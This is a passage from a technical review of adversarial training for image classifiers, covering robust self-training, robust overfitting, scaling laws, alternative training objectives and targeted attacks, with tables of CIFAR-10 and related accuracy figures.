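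Whether this is an improvement depends on the inputs. If the two features are uncorrelated, with a mean square of 1 for the first and 10 for the second, the average squared error on clean inputs rises from 1 to 0.25 × 1 + 0.25 × 10 = 2.75. Fitting a correct example makes the learner worse in this case because it moves some of the error onto the second feature, which has a larger effect on the output.

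Raghunathan and colleagues also give an example in which the true function is a staircase. A straight line through a few training points follows it well. Adding nearby points at the same heights forces the fitted curve to be flat around each training point, and the smoothest curve that does this strays far from the staircase where there are no data.

The damage disappears once the examples determine all the parameters, so on this account the loss of clean accuracy should shrink as the training set grows. On CIFAR-10, the gap in clean error between adversarial and ordinary training did shrink with more labelled images. Raghunathan and colleagues take this to suggest that the gap would vanish with infinite data. That is a long extrapolation from a dataset of this size, and it would fail if photographs resembled the example of Tsipras and colleagues, where no classifier is both accurate and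 robust.

### Robust self-training

More labelled images are expensive, but robustness mostly requires a model to give the same answer throughout an image's neighbourhood, and a learner can practise that without knowing the right answer. Robust self-training, which Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, tested on standard benchmarks, has three steps:

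1. Train an ordinary network on the labelled images.
2. Use it to label a large collection of unlabelled images.
3. Train a robust network on both sets.

In the Gaussian task of Schmidt and colleagues, robust learning with guessed labels needs only as many true labels as ordinary learning does, and the extra examples can all be unlabelled. The guessed labels are right more often than wrong, so averaging over enough of them cancels the noise and still points w towards θ.

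Raghunathan and colleagues prove that a version of the method also removes the rise in clean error in their regression setting. Among all parameters that fit the labelled data and resist the attack, it chooses those whose predictions on unlabelled inputs are closest to the ordinary model's. In the three-parameter example, this kind of choice gives roughly 0.91 and 0.09 for the first two parameters and a clean error of 0.09, compared with 1 for ordinary training. More generally, the clean error is never higher than the ordinary model's, and the robust error equals the clean error. The proof assumes unlimited unlabelled data, an exactly linear target and perturbations that never change the correct answer.

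The benefit is smaller in real networks. Both groups used 500,000 extra images from 80 Million Tiny Images, the collection CIFAR-10 was drawn from. The table combines their results for perturbations of up to 8/255. The PGD attacks used to measure robust accuracy differ slightly between rows.

| Training | Extra images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | None | 95.2% | 0.8% |
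| Ordinary self-training | 500,000 | 96.4% | 0.3% |
| Mądry and colleagues | None | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| Robust self-training, Mądry loss | 500,000 | 91.8% | 58.5% |
| TRADES | None | 84.9% | 55.4% |
| Robust self-training, TRADES loss | 500,000 | 89.7% | 62.5% |

The extra images help ordinary training too, so the fair comparison is between rows with the same data. Adding half a million images cuts the shortfall in clean accuracy by more than a third, from 7.9 points to 4.6 for the Mądry loss and from 10.3 to 6.7 for TRADES.

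The guessed labels matter as well as the images. A method that used the same images only to keep predictions stable, without labelling them, had 83.2% clean accuracy, lower than TRADES without extra data. But true labels would add little beyond the guessed ones. On SVHN, Carmon and colleagues removed the labels from 531,000 images and still gained 4 to 10 points of robust accuracy, and restoring the labels added at most one more point. *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019) reports a similar result on CIFAR-10, where unlabelled images gave over 95% of the improvement from the same number of labelled ones.

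### Robust overfitting

Too little data also hurts robustness late in training. Ordinary networks usually keep improving on test images, or at least don't get worse, when training continues long after they fit the training set. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, showed that adversarially trained networks do get worse on attacked test images, and called this robust overfitting. On CIFAR-10, robust test error dropped to 43.2% just after the first cut in the learning rate, about halfway through training. It then climbed to 51.4% by the end, while error on attacked training images kept falling.

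The table gives test accuracy at the most robust point in training and at the end of training, for ℓ∞ attacks of size 8/255 (4/255 on ImageNet).

| Dataset | Robust, best point | Robust, end | Clean, best point | Clean, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 61.0% | 54.4% | 89.8% | 90.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 56.8% | 48.6% | 86.1% | 86.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 28.1% | 21.4% | 52.7% | 54.1% |
| ImageNet | 37.3% | 14.5% | 63.0% | 49.5% |

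On the three smaller datasets, clean accuracy rises slightly while robust accuracy falls by 7 or 8 points. Robust overfitting is therefore a poor explanation for the lost clean accuracy, and stopping early makes that loss slightly larger. ImageNet is the exception, but Rice and colleagues started those runs from networks that someone else had already trained, and the results varied widely between epochs.

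The simplest remedy for overfitting is to stop training early. Rice and colleagues held out 1,000 training images, tracked robust accuracy on them, and kept the version of the network that scored highest. This gave a ResNet-18 53.1% robust accuracy. None of the other usual remedies did as well when training ran to the end. Weight decay reached 44.8%, mixup (which trains on blends of two images) 50.9%, and cutout (which blanks out part of each image) 51.2%. Only combining early stopping with extra unlabelled images did clearly better, at 59.8%.

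Early stopping also changes how the original TRADES results look. The published TRADES code stops one epoch after the first cut in the learning rate, close to the best point, whereas the released model of Mądry and colleagues had about 47% robust accuracy. When Rice and colleagues chose the best point for plain PGD training too, it reached 57.7% under the attack from the TRADES paper, slightly above the 56.6% reported for TRADES. Much of the apparent advantage of TRADES in robust accuracy came from when training stopped. (These are PGD figures, and AutoAttack might separate the two methods differently.)

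### Memorising labels that are too certain

Dong, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training*, trace robust overfitting to memorisation. To test how much a robust network can memorise, they gave every CIFAR-10 training image a random label. TRADES still reached nearly 100% accuracy on the training images, both clean and attacked. Standard PGD training failed to learn because its gradients changed too abruptly from step to step, but it succeeded when they started with the clean loss and phased in the adversarial one. The network was large enough in both cases, so the failure came from the training method.

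One proposed explanation for robust overfitting is that the training labels are too certain. A picture of a cat near the boundary with "dog" may look ambiguous after an attacker changes it, but its label still assigns "cat" a probability of 1. Late in training, the network fits such labels by memorising individual images, which makes its predictions less stable on new ones.

They offer two pieces of evidence. Robust overfitting disappears at small perturbation budgets, where an attack can't make an image very ambiguous. The same images are also hard for two separately trained networks, with a rank correlation of 0.85 between their losses. Both findings fit the explanation, but they also fit others. In the theory of Schmidt and colleagues, a smaller budget also reduces the number of examples needed, and some images could be hard for reasons unrelated to their labels.

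Their remedy, temporal ensembling, keeps a running average of the network's past predictions for each image and penalises departures from it. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with standard PGD training, accuracy under AutoAttack fell from 47.7% at its best point to 41.8% at the end. With temporal ensembling it fell only from 50.6% to 49.6%, but final clean accuracy was 82.8%, down from 84.8% without it. Another method, which averages network weights and trains on softened labels from other networks, did about as well under AutoAttack, with 49.8% at the end, and had a higher clean accuracy of 85.3%.

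Fitting the training set perfectly isn't always harmful. Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers*, prove that a simplified transformer can reach almost zero robust training loss and still have low robust test error. The proof requires the signal to be strong enough relative to the noise, and the adversarial perturbations to be small relative to the signal. In their artificial data, one patch of each image carries a clean signal and the rest are pure noise, so the signal is much easier to learn than it would be in photographs.

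### How many parameters does robustness need?

A network may also be too small. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, measure robustness by the Lipschitz constant, which is the most that a model's output can change per unit of ℓ2 change in the input. A model with a small Lipschitz constant is smooth, so small attacks can't move its output far. For n training examples with d dimensions and noisy labels, they prove that any model with p parameters that fits the data better than the noise should allow satisfies, up to constants and logarithms,

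Lipschitz constant ≥ √(nd/p)

About n parameters are enough to fit n examples. Fitting them smoothly takes about nd.

The argument starts with one fixed smooth function and random labels of +1 and −1. When the input dimension d is high, a smooth function is close to its average value almost everywhere (the "isoperimetry" condition), so it can't often be near +1 and often near −1. The probability that it fits all n labels is at most about e^(−nd/L²), where L is its Lipschitz constant. A model with p parameters can represent roughly e^p different functions, so p must be at least about nd/L² for one of them to have a reasonable chance of fitting.

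Bubeck and Sellke compare this with real data, in a discussion they call highly speculative. Images don't fill the whole space of pixel values, so d should be an effective dimension, smaller than the number of pixels. For MNIST they take d to be 15 to 150, which gives one to ten million parameters. In the experiments of Mądry and colleagues, robust accuracy on MNIST jumped at about 200,000 parameters and was still rising at three million. For ImageNet, Bubeck and Sellke suggest that robust models need 10 to 100 billion parameters, whereas the robust networks of the time had at most about a billion.

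The ImageNet figure assumes an effective dimension in the thousands. Bubeck and Sellke also cite an estimate of about 40, which would lower the requirement to about 600 million parameters, a size that robust networks had already reached. They warn that such estimates may not suit their theorem, so the theorem is little help in deciding how large an ImageNet model should be.

The theorem is also limited as an explanation of the accuracy loss because it applies only to models that fit noisy labels. Bubeck and Sellke point out that a learner can avoid this by stopping training earlier. The theorem also depends on isoperimetry. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) drops that condition and concludes that a number of parameters proportional to n may be enough. For arbitrary data, the lower bound on the Lipschitz constant grows only like n^(1/d). For CIFAR-10, with 50,000 images and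 3,072 dimensions, n^(1/d) is about 1.004, so the bound is almost uninformative.

Bubeck and Sellke left open how smoothness on the training data relates to robust accuracy on new data. *Does Order Matter* (More, Das and colleagues, 2026) connects the two mathematically, with a general bound that also grows like n^(1/d). A finer version for models with low training error also depends on the perturbation budget.

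Experiments show that using a larger network helps only moderately and, without more data, recovers little of the clean accuracy lost to adversarial training. Rice and colleagues found that wider networks had higher robust accuracy both at their best checkpoint and at the end of training. In Hou and Liu's experiments at 8/255, the larger WideResNet-28-10 lost about two points less clean accuracy than ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, but about one point more on Tiny-ImageNet.

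### Scaling laws for adversarial training

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) measured the effects of data and model size together in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. Real images were in short supply, so they generated new ones with diffusion models and similar image generators. They varied the generator and its number of steps to make seven collections of different quality, with FIDs from 35.54 down to 1.65. FID compares the statistics of generated and real images and is lower when the two are more alike.

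They trained WideResNets with 6 million to 316 million parameters on 5 million to 100 million of these images, using TRADES with a budget of 8/255. The networks saw nearly every image only once, so memorising individual images had little chance to affect the results. Bartoldson and colleagues then fitted a formula for test loss, where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training images. With their fitted constants, it is

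L = 6.69/N^0.24 + 9.89 · (1 + FID)^(−0.28)/D^0.23 + 0.48 · (1 + FID)^0.16

The first term falls as the network grows, and the second falls as the dataset grows. Doubling N or D reduces the corresponding term by about 15%. Only better images reduce the third term, which has a minimum of 0.48. L is the TRADES loss, which combines clean and robust performance. Robust accuracy under a 40-step PGD attack is about 1.26 − 0.75L.

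The formula gives a direct, if rough, estimate of what limits a given model. Take a network with 267 million parameters, trained on 100 million of the best generated images. Its predicted loss is 0.73, which corresponds to about 71% robust accuracy. The other 29 points divide up as follows:

| Limit | Loss | Robust accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|
| Model size | 0.06 | 5 points |
| Number of images | 0.11 | 8 points |
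| Quality of images | 0.08 | 6 points |
| Left over with unlimited, perfect data | 0.48 | 10 points |

For a network like this, more and better images would help more than a larger model. Bartoldson and colleagues found that the previous record-holder was too large for its computing budget. They trained a network less than a third of its size on more images with the same budget, and its accuracy under AutoAttack was about one point higher, at 71.59%, with 93.11% clean accuracy.

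Their largest model processed 500 million training samples, drawn from 300 million different generated images and some real CIFAR-10 images. This model, the RobustBench leader described earlier, reached 93.68% clean accuracy and 73.71% under AutoAttack. Another network trained only on generated images reached 93.27% and 71.7%, so real images aren't essential at this scale, although the generators learned from real ones.

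### Is there a ceiling near 90%?

With perfect images and no limit on size, the formula gives a robust accuracy of about 90%. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that people would also classify about 90% of the attacked test images correctly, and that approaching this level by scaling alone would take roughly 10^30 arithmetic operations, compared with a little over 10^21 for their best model. Running 10^30 operations would take 25,000 of the leading chips of 2024 about 3,000 years. With that much computation, the formula gives the highest robust accuracy for a network with a few trillion parameters trained on tens of trillions of images.

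These forecasts extend a curve about nine orders of magnitude beyond the data, and they depend on the choice of curve. A second formula, with a more complicated term for image quality, fits about as well and puts the ceiling at roughly 87%. A third approach extends the trend in the best loss at each amount of computation, without assuming a floor. For one set of generated images, it predicts a loss of 0.50 at 10^25 operations, below the first formula's floor of 0.56 for those images. A trend without a floor can't continue forever, because the loss would approach zero even on images that nobody can classify. The experiments didn't reach the region where the curves separate, so they don't establish a ceiling at 90% or a requirement of 10^30 operations.

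The constants are also specific to one family of networks and one training method. Wu and colleagues' vision transformer has already passed the best WideResNet on both measures, using a sixth as many generated images. Bartoldson and colleagues had argued that progress had to come from better architectures and training algorithms because scaling up the existing ones was too expensive.

### How much of the gap has closed

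The CIFAR-10 model of Mądry and colleagues has a clean accuracy of 87.3% and a robust accuracy of 44.0% under AutoAttack. The model of Bartoldson and colleagues raises these to 93.7% and 73.7%. If no model can exceed 90% under attack, the gain in robust accuracy is about two thirds of what was possible.

How much of the lost clean accuracy adversarially trained models have recovered depends on which ordinary model they are compared with. Compared with an ordinary wide network trained on CIFAR-10 alone, which reaches 95.2%, their shortfall has dropped from 7.9 points to 1.5, or by about 80%. Compared with the best ordinary model, at 99.5%, it has dropped from 12.2 points to 5.8, or by about half. The 80% figure overstates the recovery, because an ordinary network would also benefit from hundreds of millions of extra images. Data and scale also don't account for all of the improvement, since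 the newer model uses weight averaging, softened labels and a different activation function as well.

The gap in clean accuracy between ordinary and robust training shrank by a little over a third when both used the same extra images, though that comparison added only 500,000. Limited data therefore clearly causes part of the gap on CIFAR-10. The remaining few points could come from data that are still too scarce or imperfect, from the training objective, or from a real conflict between accuracy and robustness. These experiments cannot distinguish between those explanations.

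## Can a different training objective reduce the cost?

Changing the training objective can recover several points of clean accuracy without extra data and with little or no loss of robust accuracy. The best-supported gain over TRADES on CIFAR-10 is between 6 and 7 points. Some larger reported gains probably come from testing with attacks that were too weak or didn't suit the defence.

### Moving along the curve or moving the curve

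Changing λ in TRADES shifts the balance between clean and robust accuracy. When Zhang and colleagues lowered 1/λ from 5 to 2, their ResNet-18 gained 3.5 points of clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and lost 2.4 points of robust accuracy. Adjusting the training budget has a similar effect. Hou and Liu cite earlier work in which this adjustment alone let plain adversarial training match the trade-offs of other objectives. A new objective improves the trade-off only if it reaches a combination of clean and robust accuracy that these adjustments can't.

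Many papers rank methods by the sum or average of clean and robust accuracy, which can reward a method for moving along the trade-off curve. In the λ experiment, the sum rises from 132.4 to 133.5 when 1/λ goes from 5 to 3, although the method is the same. It is safer to compare both accuracies with those of a baseline that uses the same network and data, and to ask how much robust accuracy the baseline would lose to reach the same clean accuracy. Unless stated otherwise, robust accuracy below means accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255.

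### Clean and attacked images that pull in different directions

The stability term in TRADES can bring the clean and attacked predictions together by moving either one. In *Rethinking Invariance Regularization in Adversarial Training to Improve Robustness-Accuracy Trade-off*, Waseda, Chang and Echizen (2024) argue that only moving the attacked image's features towards the clean ones is useful, because this repairs the damage from the attack. Moving the clean features towards the attacked ones damages the clean features too, and its gradient can oppose the gradient that improves classification.

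Their method, AR-AT, compares features inside the network rather than final predictions, and makes three changes:

1. It treats the clean features as a fixed target, so the consistency loss can't move them.
2. It adds a small network that predicts the clean features from the attacked ones. This is meant to absorb some of the variation between attacks, so that the classifier's own weights fluctuate less.
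3. It gives clean and attacked images separate batch normalisation layers. These layers rescale each feature using its average and spread over many images. Attacked images have different averages, so shared layers end up with settings that suit neither kind.

After training, AR-AT discards the small network and the clean normalisation layers, leaving an ordinary classifier that handles every image the same way. Each cell below gives clean accuracy, then robust accuracy, in percent.

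| Dataset and network | Plain adversarial training | TRADES | AR-AT |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 83.77 / 42.42 | 81.25 / 48.54 | 87.93 / 49.19 |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-34-10 | 86.06 / 46.26 | 84.33 / 51.75 | 90.81 / 51.19 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 55.82 / 19.50 | 54.74 / 23.60 | 67.72 / 23.54 |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-34-10 | 59.83 / 23.94 | 57.61 / 26.88 | 72.23 / 24.97 |

In both ResNet-18 rows, AR-AT has much higher clean accuracy than TRADES and about the same robust accuracy, so it improves the trade-off between the two. On CIFAR-100, its 13-point gain is more than half of the clean accuracy that TRADES loses relative to the ordinary ResNet-18 that Hou and Liu trained. With the larger network on CIFAR-100, AR-AT has 14.6 points more clean accuracy than TRADES and 1.9 points less robust accuracy. That is still far less robust accuracy lost per point of clean accuracy gained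 than anywhere in the λ experiment.

The comparison with plain adversarial training overstates AR-AT's advantage in robust accuracy, because that baseline is weak. *Robust Alignment* reports 46.74% robust accuracy for plain adversarial training of the same network on CIFAR-10, using the best checkpoint from each run. Against that figure, AR-AT's advantage shrinks from 6.8 points to 2.5.

Waseda and colleagues also tested how much each change contributes. The last column below gives the average cosine similarity between the gradients of the classification and consistency losses, which is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Robust accuracy here is accuracy under 20-step PGD, and the method compares features at only one layer.

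| Changes | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (PGD) | Gradient similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.93% | 48.89% | 0.06 |
| Fixed target | 82.47% | 48.57% | 0.68 |
| Separate normalisation | 84.35% | 51.34% | 0.14 |
| Fixed target and separate normalisation | 85.51% | 51.46% | 0.59 |
| All three | 86.29% | 52.40% | 0.52 |

Fixing the target removed most of the gradient conflict but didn't improve clean or robust accuracy. Separate normalisation improved both while leaving the gradients nearly perpendicular. Gradient conflict therefore explains at most part of the trade-off, and it seems to matter only once the normalisation problem is solved.

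Normalisation has a large effect on both clean accuracy and robustness. When Waseda and colleagues kept the clean normalisation layers at test time and changed no other weights, clean accuracy rose from 87.93% to 92.84%, while accuracy under PGD fell from 52.13% to 1.98%. This dependence on normalisation also limits where the method applies, since transformers typically use a different kind.

The same changes help TRADES itself. A fixed target, separate normalisation and an added loss on attacked images raised a ResNet-18's clean accuracy from 81.25% to 85.62%, while robust accuracy stayed at about 48.5%. Judging by the λ experiment, unmodified TRADES would have lost about four points of robust accuracy to gain that much clean accuracy. An older method, LBGAT, trains the robust network to match a separate network's predictions on clean images. It does about as well, with 85.50% clean accuracy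 and 49.26% robust accuracy. Waseda and colleagues suggest that it works for the same reasons, since two separate networks share neither gradients nor normalisation layers.

### Adjusting the gradients directly

Xue, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Conflict-Aware Adversarial Training*, keep both losses but change how each training step combines them. At every step, the method computes the gradient of the clean loss, g_c, and of the attacked loss, g_a, and measures the cosine φ of the angle between them. It then compares φ with a chosen threshold γ, such as 0.8:

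- If φ is above γ, the gradients agree well enough and the method follows g_c alone.
- Otherwise, it adds just enough of g_c to g_a to bring the cosine between the result and g_c up to γ.

Suppose g_c = (1, 0), g_a = (0, 1) and γ = 0.8. The gradients are perpendicular, so φ is 0, and the method follows (1.33, 1), whose cosine with g_c is 0.8. A simple average would weight the two gradients equally. The larger the angle between the gradients, the more weight the method gives the clean one relative to the attacked one.

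Xue and colleagues motivate this with the case where the gradients are equal and opposite, so averaging them gives zero and training gets stuck. But their formula also gives zero in that case.

On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18's clean accuracy reportedly rose from 82.39% to 86.59%, and its accuracy under PGD at 8/255 from 47.03% to 74.42%. However, accuracy under PGD was still 70.33% at 32/255, which suggests that the attack was failing to find adversarial examples that existed. Even the plain baseline kept 38.77% at 32/255, whereas *New Paradigm of Adversarial Training* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reports 0.39% for a plain adversarially trained ResNet-18 under AutoAttack at the same budget.

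Other attacks also reduce the advantage. AutoPGD, which adjusts its own step size, lowered the new method's accuracy to 63.01% at 8/255. Under a targeted attack at 32/255, the method scored 40.44%, below the baseline's 45.07%. The main CIFAR-10 comparison doesn't include the full AutoAttack. Xue and colleagues did use it on CIFAR-100, where they describe the gains as more limited. The CIFAR-10 figures are therefore poor evidence that the method improves the trade-off between clean accuracy and robustness.

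### The same budget for every image

Plain adversarial training attacks every image with the full budget, even those already very close to the decision boundary. Researchers disagree about whether such images deserve more attention or less. GAIRAT gives them more weight and reaches 83.22% clean and 33.35% robust accuracy in the figures Wang and colleagues collected for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. HAT, which reduces the excess margin that adversarial training creates, reaches 84.90% and 49.08%. The comparison is rough because the figures come from different papers.

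*Robust Alignment* tested the effect of these images. It defines a boundary image as a correctly classified training image that the network misclassifies under an attack with a tenth of the budget, 0.8/255. The final network was about as robust as before when boundary images were attacked with only that tenth of the budget during training, or not attacked at all. Moderate perturbations of these images gave it higher clean accuracy. Reducing the perturbations on the other images made the network much less robust.

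The finding may be less surprising than it sounds, because boundary images are probably rare. In Hou and Liu's ResNet-18 trained at 8/255, a PGD attack of 1/255 changes the answer from right to wrong on only about 4% of test images. If the share of boundary images is similar during training, changing how the method treats them could hardly change robustness much.

The method built on this finding, RAAT, trains on boundary images with the smaller perturbations and adds a consistency term:

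1. Make two versions of each image, for example by cropping it differently.
2. Attack both versions and blend the two attacked images.
3. Train the network so that its prediction for the blend matches the same blend of its predictions for the two clean versions.

One idea is to train the network so that its internal features change steadily as the perturbation grows, as long as the answer stays the same. Ordinary adversarial training does not train the network to distinguish a slightly altered image of a cat from a heavily altered one.

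On CIFAR-10, RAAT slightly improved both clean and robust accuracy over plain adversarial training. With a ResNet-18, clean accuracy rose from 82.92% to 83.69% and robust accuracy from 46.74% to 47.94%. TRADES had 79.67% clean and 47.62% robust accuracy. With a WideResNet-28-10, RAAT raised clean accuracy from 87.49% to 87.54% and robust accuracy from 50.96% to 51.76%. An earlier method that also rewards consistent predictions came within 0.3 points of RAAT on both measures with ResNet-18, a difference about as large as the variation between runs.

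Hou and Liu instead train one network on randomly drawn budgets, with extra weight on clean images, and provide the budget as an input each time. A small added network converts the budget into a scale and a shift for each feature, so the same weights can behave differently at different budgets. Their main results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 are 93.85% clean accuracy and 45.16% accuracy under PGD at 8/255.

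No single setting achieves both. The clean figure requires setting the assumed attack budget to zero, and the network's accuracy under PGD at 8/255 is then only 11.68%. If the defender always assumes a budget of 8/255, clean accuracy is 87.44%. The network then beats the paper's plain network trained at 8/255 by about 3 points on clean images and 2 under PGD, but its accuracy under AutoAttack is lower, at 25.28% compared with 31.29%. A plain network trained at 4/255 has 88.51% clean accuracy and 26.78% under AutoAttack at 8/255, so lowering the training budget would have given better results on both measures.

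### A second class for attacked images

Adversarial training requires a model to give a picture of a cat and its attacked version the same label. Wang and colleagues argue that this requirement is too strict. They found that models trained with four different methods mostly failed on the same attacked test images, and that up to 40% of the attacked images were misclassified under all four methods. This shows that some images are hard for all four methods, but it doesn't show that requiring the same label makes them hard.

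Their method, DUCAT, adds a dummy class for each real one, so a CIFAR-10 network has 20 outputs instead of ten. It works as follows:

1. Train with ordinary adversarial training for most of the run.
2. Then train on clean cats with a label of 75% "cat" and 25% "dummy cat", and on attacked cats with a label of 100% "dummy cat".
3. At test time, take the highest of the 20 outputs, and if it is a dummy class, replace it with the corresponding real class.

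The network no longer has to put clean and attacked cat images in the same region, and either "cat" or its dummy class counts as correct. In an early version, clean cat images were labeled 100% "cat". Accuracy was surprisingly high under the PGD attack used in training but collapsed under AutoAttack. The final version differs mainly in assigning 25% of the clean label to the dummy class.

The table shows results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. The PGD attacks use ten steps.

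| Test | Plain adversarial training | With dummy classes |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 82.92% | 88.81% |
| AutoAttack | 46.74% | 58.61% |
| Untargeted PGD | 51.81% | 65.10% |
| PGD towards a random real class | 73.02% | 70.23% |

A gain of 6 points in clean accuracy and 12 in robust accuracy would be a major advance for a small network without extra data. But the untargeted attacks can easily fail, because lowering the score for "cat" can make the network answer "dummy cat", which the last step turns back into "cat".

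Wang and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the network but not which dummy class belongs to which real class, arguing that this mapping isn't part of the network's computation. Under the usual white-box assumption, though, the attacker knows the whole defence, including the mapping. Even an attacker who didn't know it could probably work out the pairs by submitting a few clean and attacked images. The attacker could then take the higher score in each pair, which gives a ten-class classifier with the same final answers, and run AutoAttack on that classifier.

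The paper's closest test of this is an attack towards a random class, which the last step can't turn back into the right answer. The advantage in robust accuracy disappears under this attack. Wang and colleagues point out that untargeted PGD still fools the dummy-class network more often, but a random target is a weak choice, and aiming at the easiest wrong class would work better. The gain in clean accuracy is real, but we won't know how much robustness comes with it until someone attacks the paired scores.

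Combining DUCAT with TRADES helps much less. Clean accuracy falls from 79.67% to 77.74% and robust accuracy rises from 47.62% to 48.17%, which looks like the ordinary trade-off between the two.

### Protecting the informative parts of an image

Another diagnosis starts from the fragile but predictive features that Ilyas and colleagues studied. If adversarial training destroys these features in the training images, the network can't learn from them. Redgrave and Czajka (2025), in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, therefore leave the most informative parts of each image alone:

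1. Mark the important parts of the image, using either a person's annotations or the gradients of a network that has already had adversarial training.
2. Run an ordinary PGD attack on the whole image.
3. Set the perturbation to zero on the marked parts, and train on the result.

The automatic version marks the smallest set of pixel values that together account for at least half of the gradient's total size. At test time, the attacker can still change any part of the image, including the parts protected during training.

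Redgrave and Czajka tested the method with AutoAttack at budgets from 1/255 to 8/255, on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a collection of bird photographs. They report that clean accuracy rose and that robustness improved most against small attacks, which they argue matter most because people rarely notice them.

Training at a smaller budget would give a similar pattern. A small ℓ∞ attack raises the loss by roughly ε times the sum of the gradient's absolute values. Protecting the pixel values that account for half of this sum therefore weakens the attack about as much as halving ε would, to the extent that the network being trained relies on the same pixels. In Hou and Liu's experiments on CIFAR-10, lowering the training budget from 8/255 to 4/255 raised both clean accuracy and accuracy under small attacks.

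Redgrave and Czajka compare their method with five other training strategies, but not with plain adversarial training at a smaller perturbation budget, so it isn't clear whether choosing which pixels to protect works better than weakening the attack on every pixel. Another method, PART, does the opposite of theirs and reduces the perturbation on the less important pixels.

### Mixing an accurate classifier with a robust one

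MixedNUTS (2024) avoids the conflict between objectives by combining two networks that have already been trained, one for accuracy and one for robustness. Its output is a weighted average of their probabilities:

mixed probabilities = (1 − α) × accurate classifier + α × robust classifier

The robust classifier's weight, α, is at least one half. An attacker can usually make the accurate classifier output any class, so under attack the mixture has to rely on the robust classifier for the right answer. In the worst case, the accurate classifier gives a wrong class a probability of 1. Even then, the mixture is correct if the robust classifier's probability for the right class exceeds its probability for every other class by more than (1 − α)/α.

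With α = 0.6, this lead has to be more than 0.67. If the robust classifier assigns an attacked cat image probabilities of 0.85 for "cat" and 0.10 for "dog", the mixture assigns 0.51 to "cat" and at most 0.46 to "dog", so the attack fails. If the robust classifier's probabilities are instead 0.70 and 0.20, the attack can succeed.

On clean images, the accurate classifier can correct the robust one's mistakes when the robust one has low confidence. Suppose that, for a picture of a dog, the robust classifier gives dog a probability of 0.40 and cat 0.50, while the accurate one gives dog 0.95 and cat 0.05. The mixture then gives dog 0.62 and cat 0.32.

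The gain from mixing therefore depends on the robust classifier being more confident when it is right under attack than when it is wrong on clean images. Robust networks tend to have this property, and MixedNUTS strengthens it by transforming the robust network's logits with a function that has three adjustable parameters. The transformation increases large margins between the top class and the others more than small ones, without changing the robust network's predictions. If the robust network were equally confident in both cases, giving the accurate network enough weight to correct its mistakes would also allow attacks to succeed.

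MixedNUTS is the CIFAR-100 combination described earlier, with 83.08% clean and 41.80% robust accuracy. It combines the robust WideResNet-70-16 that leads that RobustBench track with an ordinary ResNet-152. For the same gain in clean accuracy, it loses far less robust accuracy than changing λ would. But it doesn't improve the robust network itself, and the defender has to run a second large network on every image.

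### Tests with tailored attacks

New defences often look strong until someone designs an attack for them, especially when they add something at test time that standard attacks don't take into account. AR-AT, RAAT and the method that protects informative pixels change only the training, so AutoAttack can compute gradients through the whole trained network. Their published results come from standard attacks rather than tailored ones. Training alone can still produce misleading gradients, but Square Attack, the random search in AutoAttack, can often expose this.

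DUCAT adds a step after the network's output, and its developers tried to bypass that step only by using random targets. Hou and Liu's network needs the defender to supply the attack budget, which a real attacker wouldn't disclose. The 41.80% for MixedNUTS comes from attacks that its developers designed specifically for the mixture.

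## Why can an attacker still force a chosen label?

Adversarial training leaves many images close enough to a decision boundary for an attacker to push them across it, and it protects much less against kinds of changes that were absent from training. However, the attacker usually has a limited choice of labels, and can often make the model label a cat as a dog but rarely as a truck.

### How often would a random target work?

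The MeanSparse model described earlier has 93.60% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 75.28% robust accuracy under AutoAttack. Out of 10,000 test images, it starts with 9,360 right, and AutoAttack flips 1,832 of them. Each flipped image has at least one wrong class within reach and at most nine. Suppose an attacker with a perfect search picks one of the nine wrong classes at random for each of the 9,360 images:

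- If every flipped image has only one reachable class, the attacker succeeds on about 204 images, or 2.2%.
- If every flipped image has all nine within reach, the attacker succeeds on all 1,832, or 19.6%.

This range is lower than the 2.7–24.7% given at the start because the earlier range also counted the 640 images the model gets wrong without an attack. The later attack that lowered this model's robust accuracy to 73.10% flips 2,050 images, which raises the range to 2.4–21.9%.

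The dummy-class experiments of Wang and colleagues give a rough idea of where in such a range a real model falls. Their plain adversarially trained ResNet-18 had 82.92% clean accuracy. Untargeted PGD lowered this to 51.81%, so it changed the prediction on about 37.5% of the images the model had classified correctly. The range for a random target is therefore 4.2% to 37.5%. When PGD aimed at a random class, accuracy fell only to 73.02%, a loss of about 12% of the correct images. Some of these probably ended up in a wrong class other than the target, so the targeted success rate was probably no more than 12%. That would mean PGD could reach at most three classes per vulnerable image on average. If the ratio of targeted to untargeted success were the same for the MeanSparse model, a random target would work on about 6% of its correct images.

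Published success rates don't always use the same denominator. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (Dong, Fu and colleagues, 2019) divides untargeted successes by the number of images the model initially gets right, but targeted successes by the total number of images, so an image that the model already mistakes for the target counts as a success without any attack.

Another measure of the attacker's freedom is how much an image must change. Brendel, Rauber and colleagues (2019), in *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation*, searched for the smallest successful changes to images. On the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model of Mądry and colleagues, the median ℓ2 change was 0.72 for any wrong label and 1.16 for a specified one, so an attacker could still force a chosen label with a change about 60% larger. For an ordinary ImageNet network, the medians were 0.13 and 0.40, a threefold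 difference. The two datasets have very different numbers of classes, so this comparison doesn't show that adversarial training narrows the gap.

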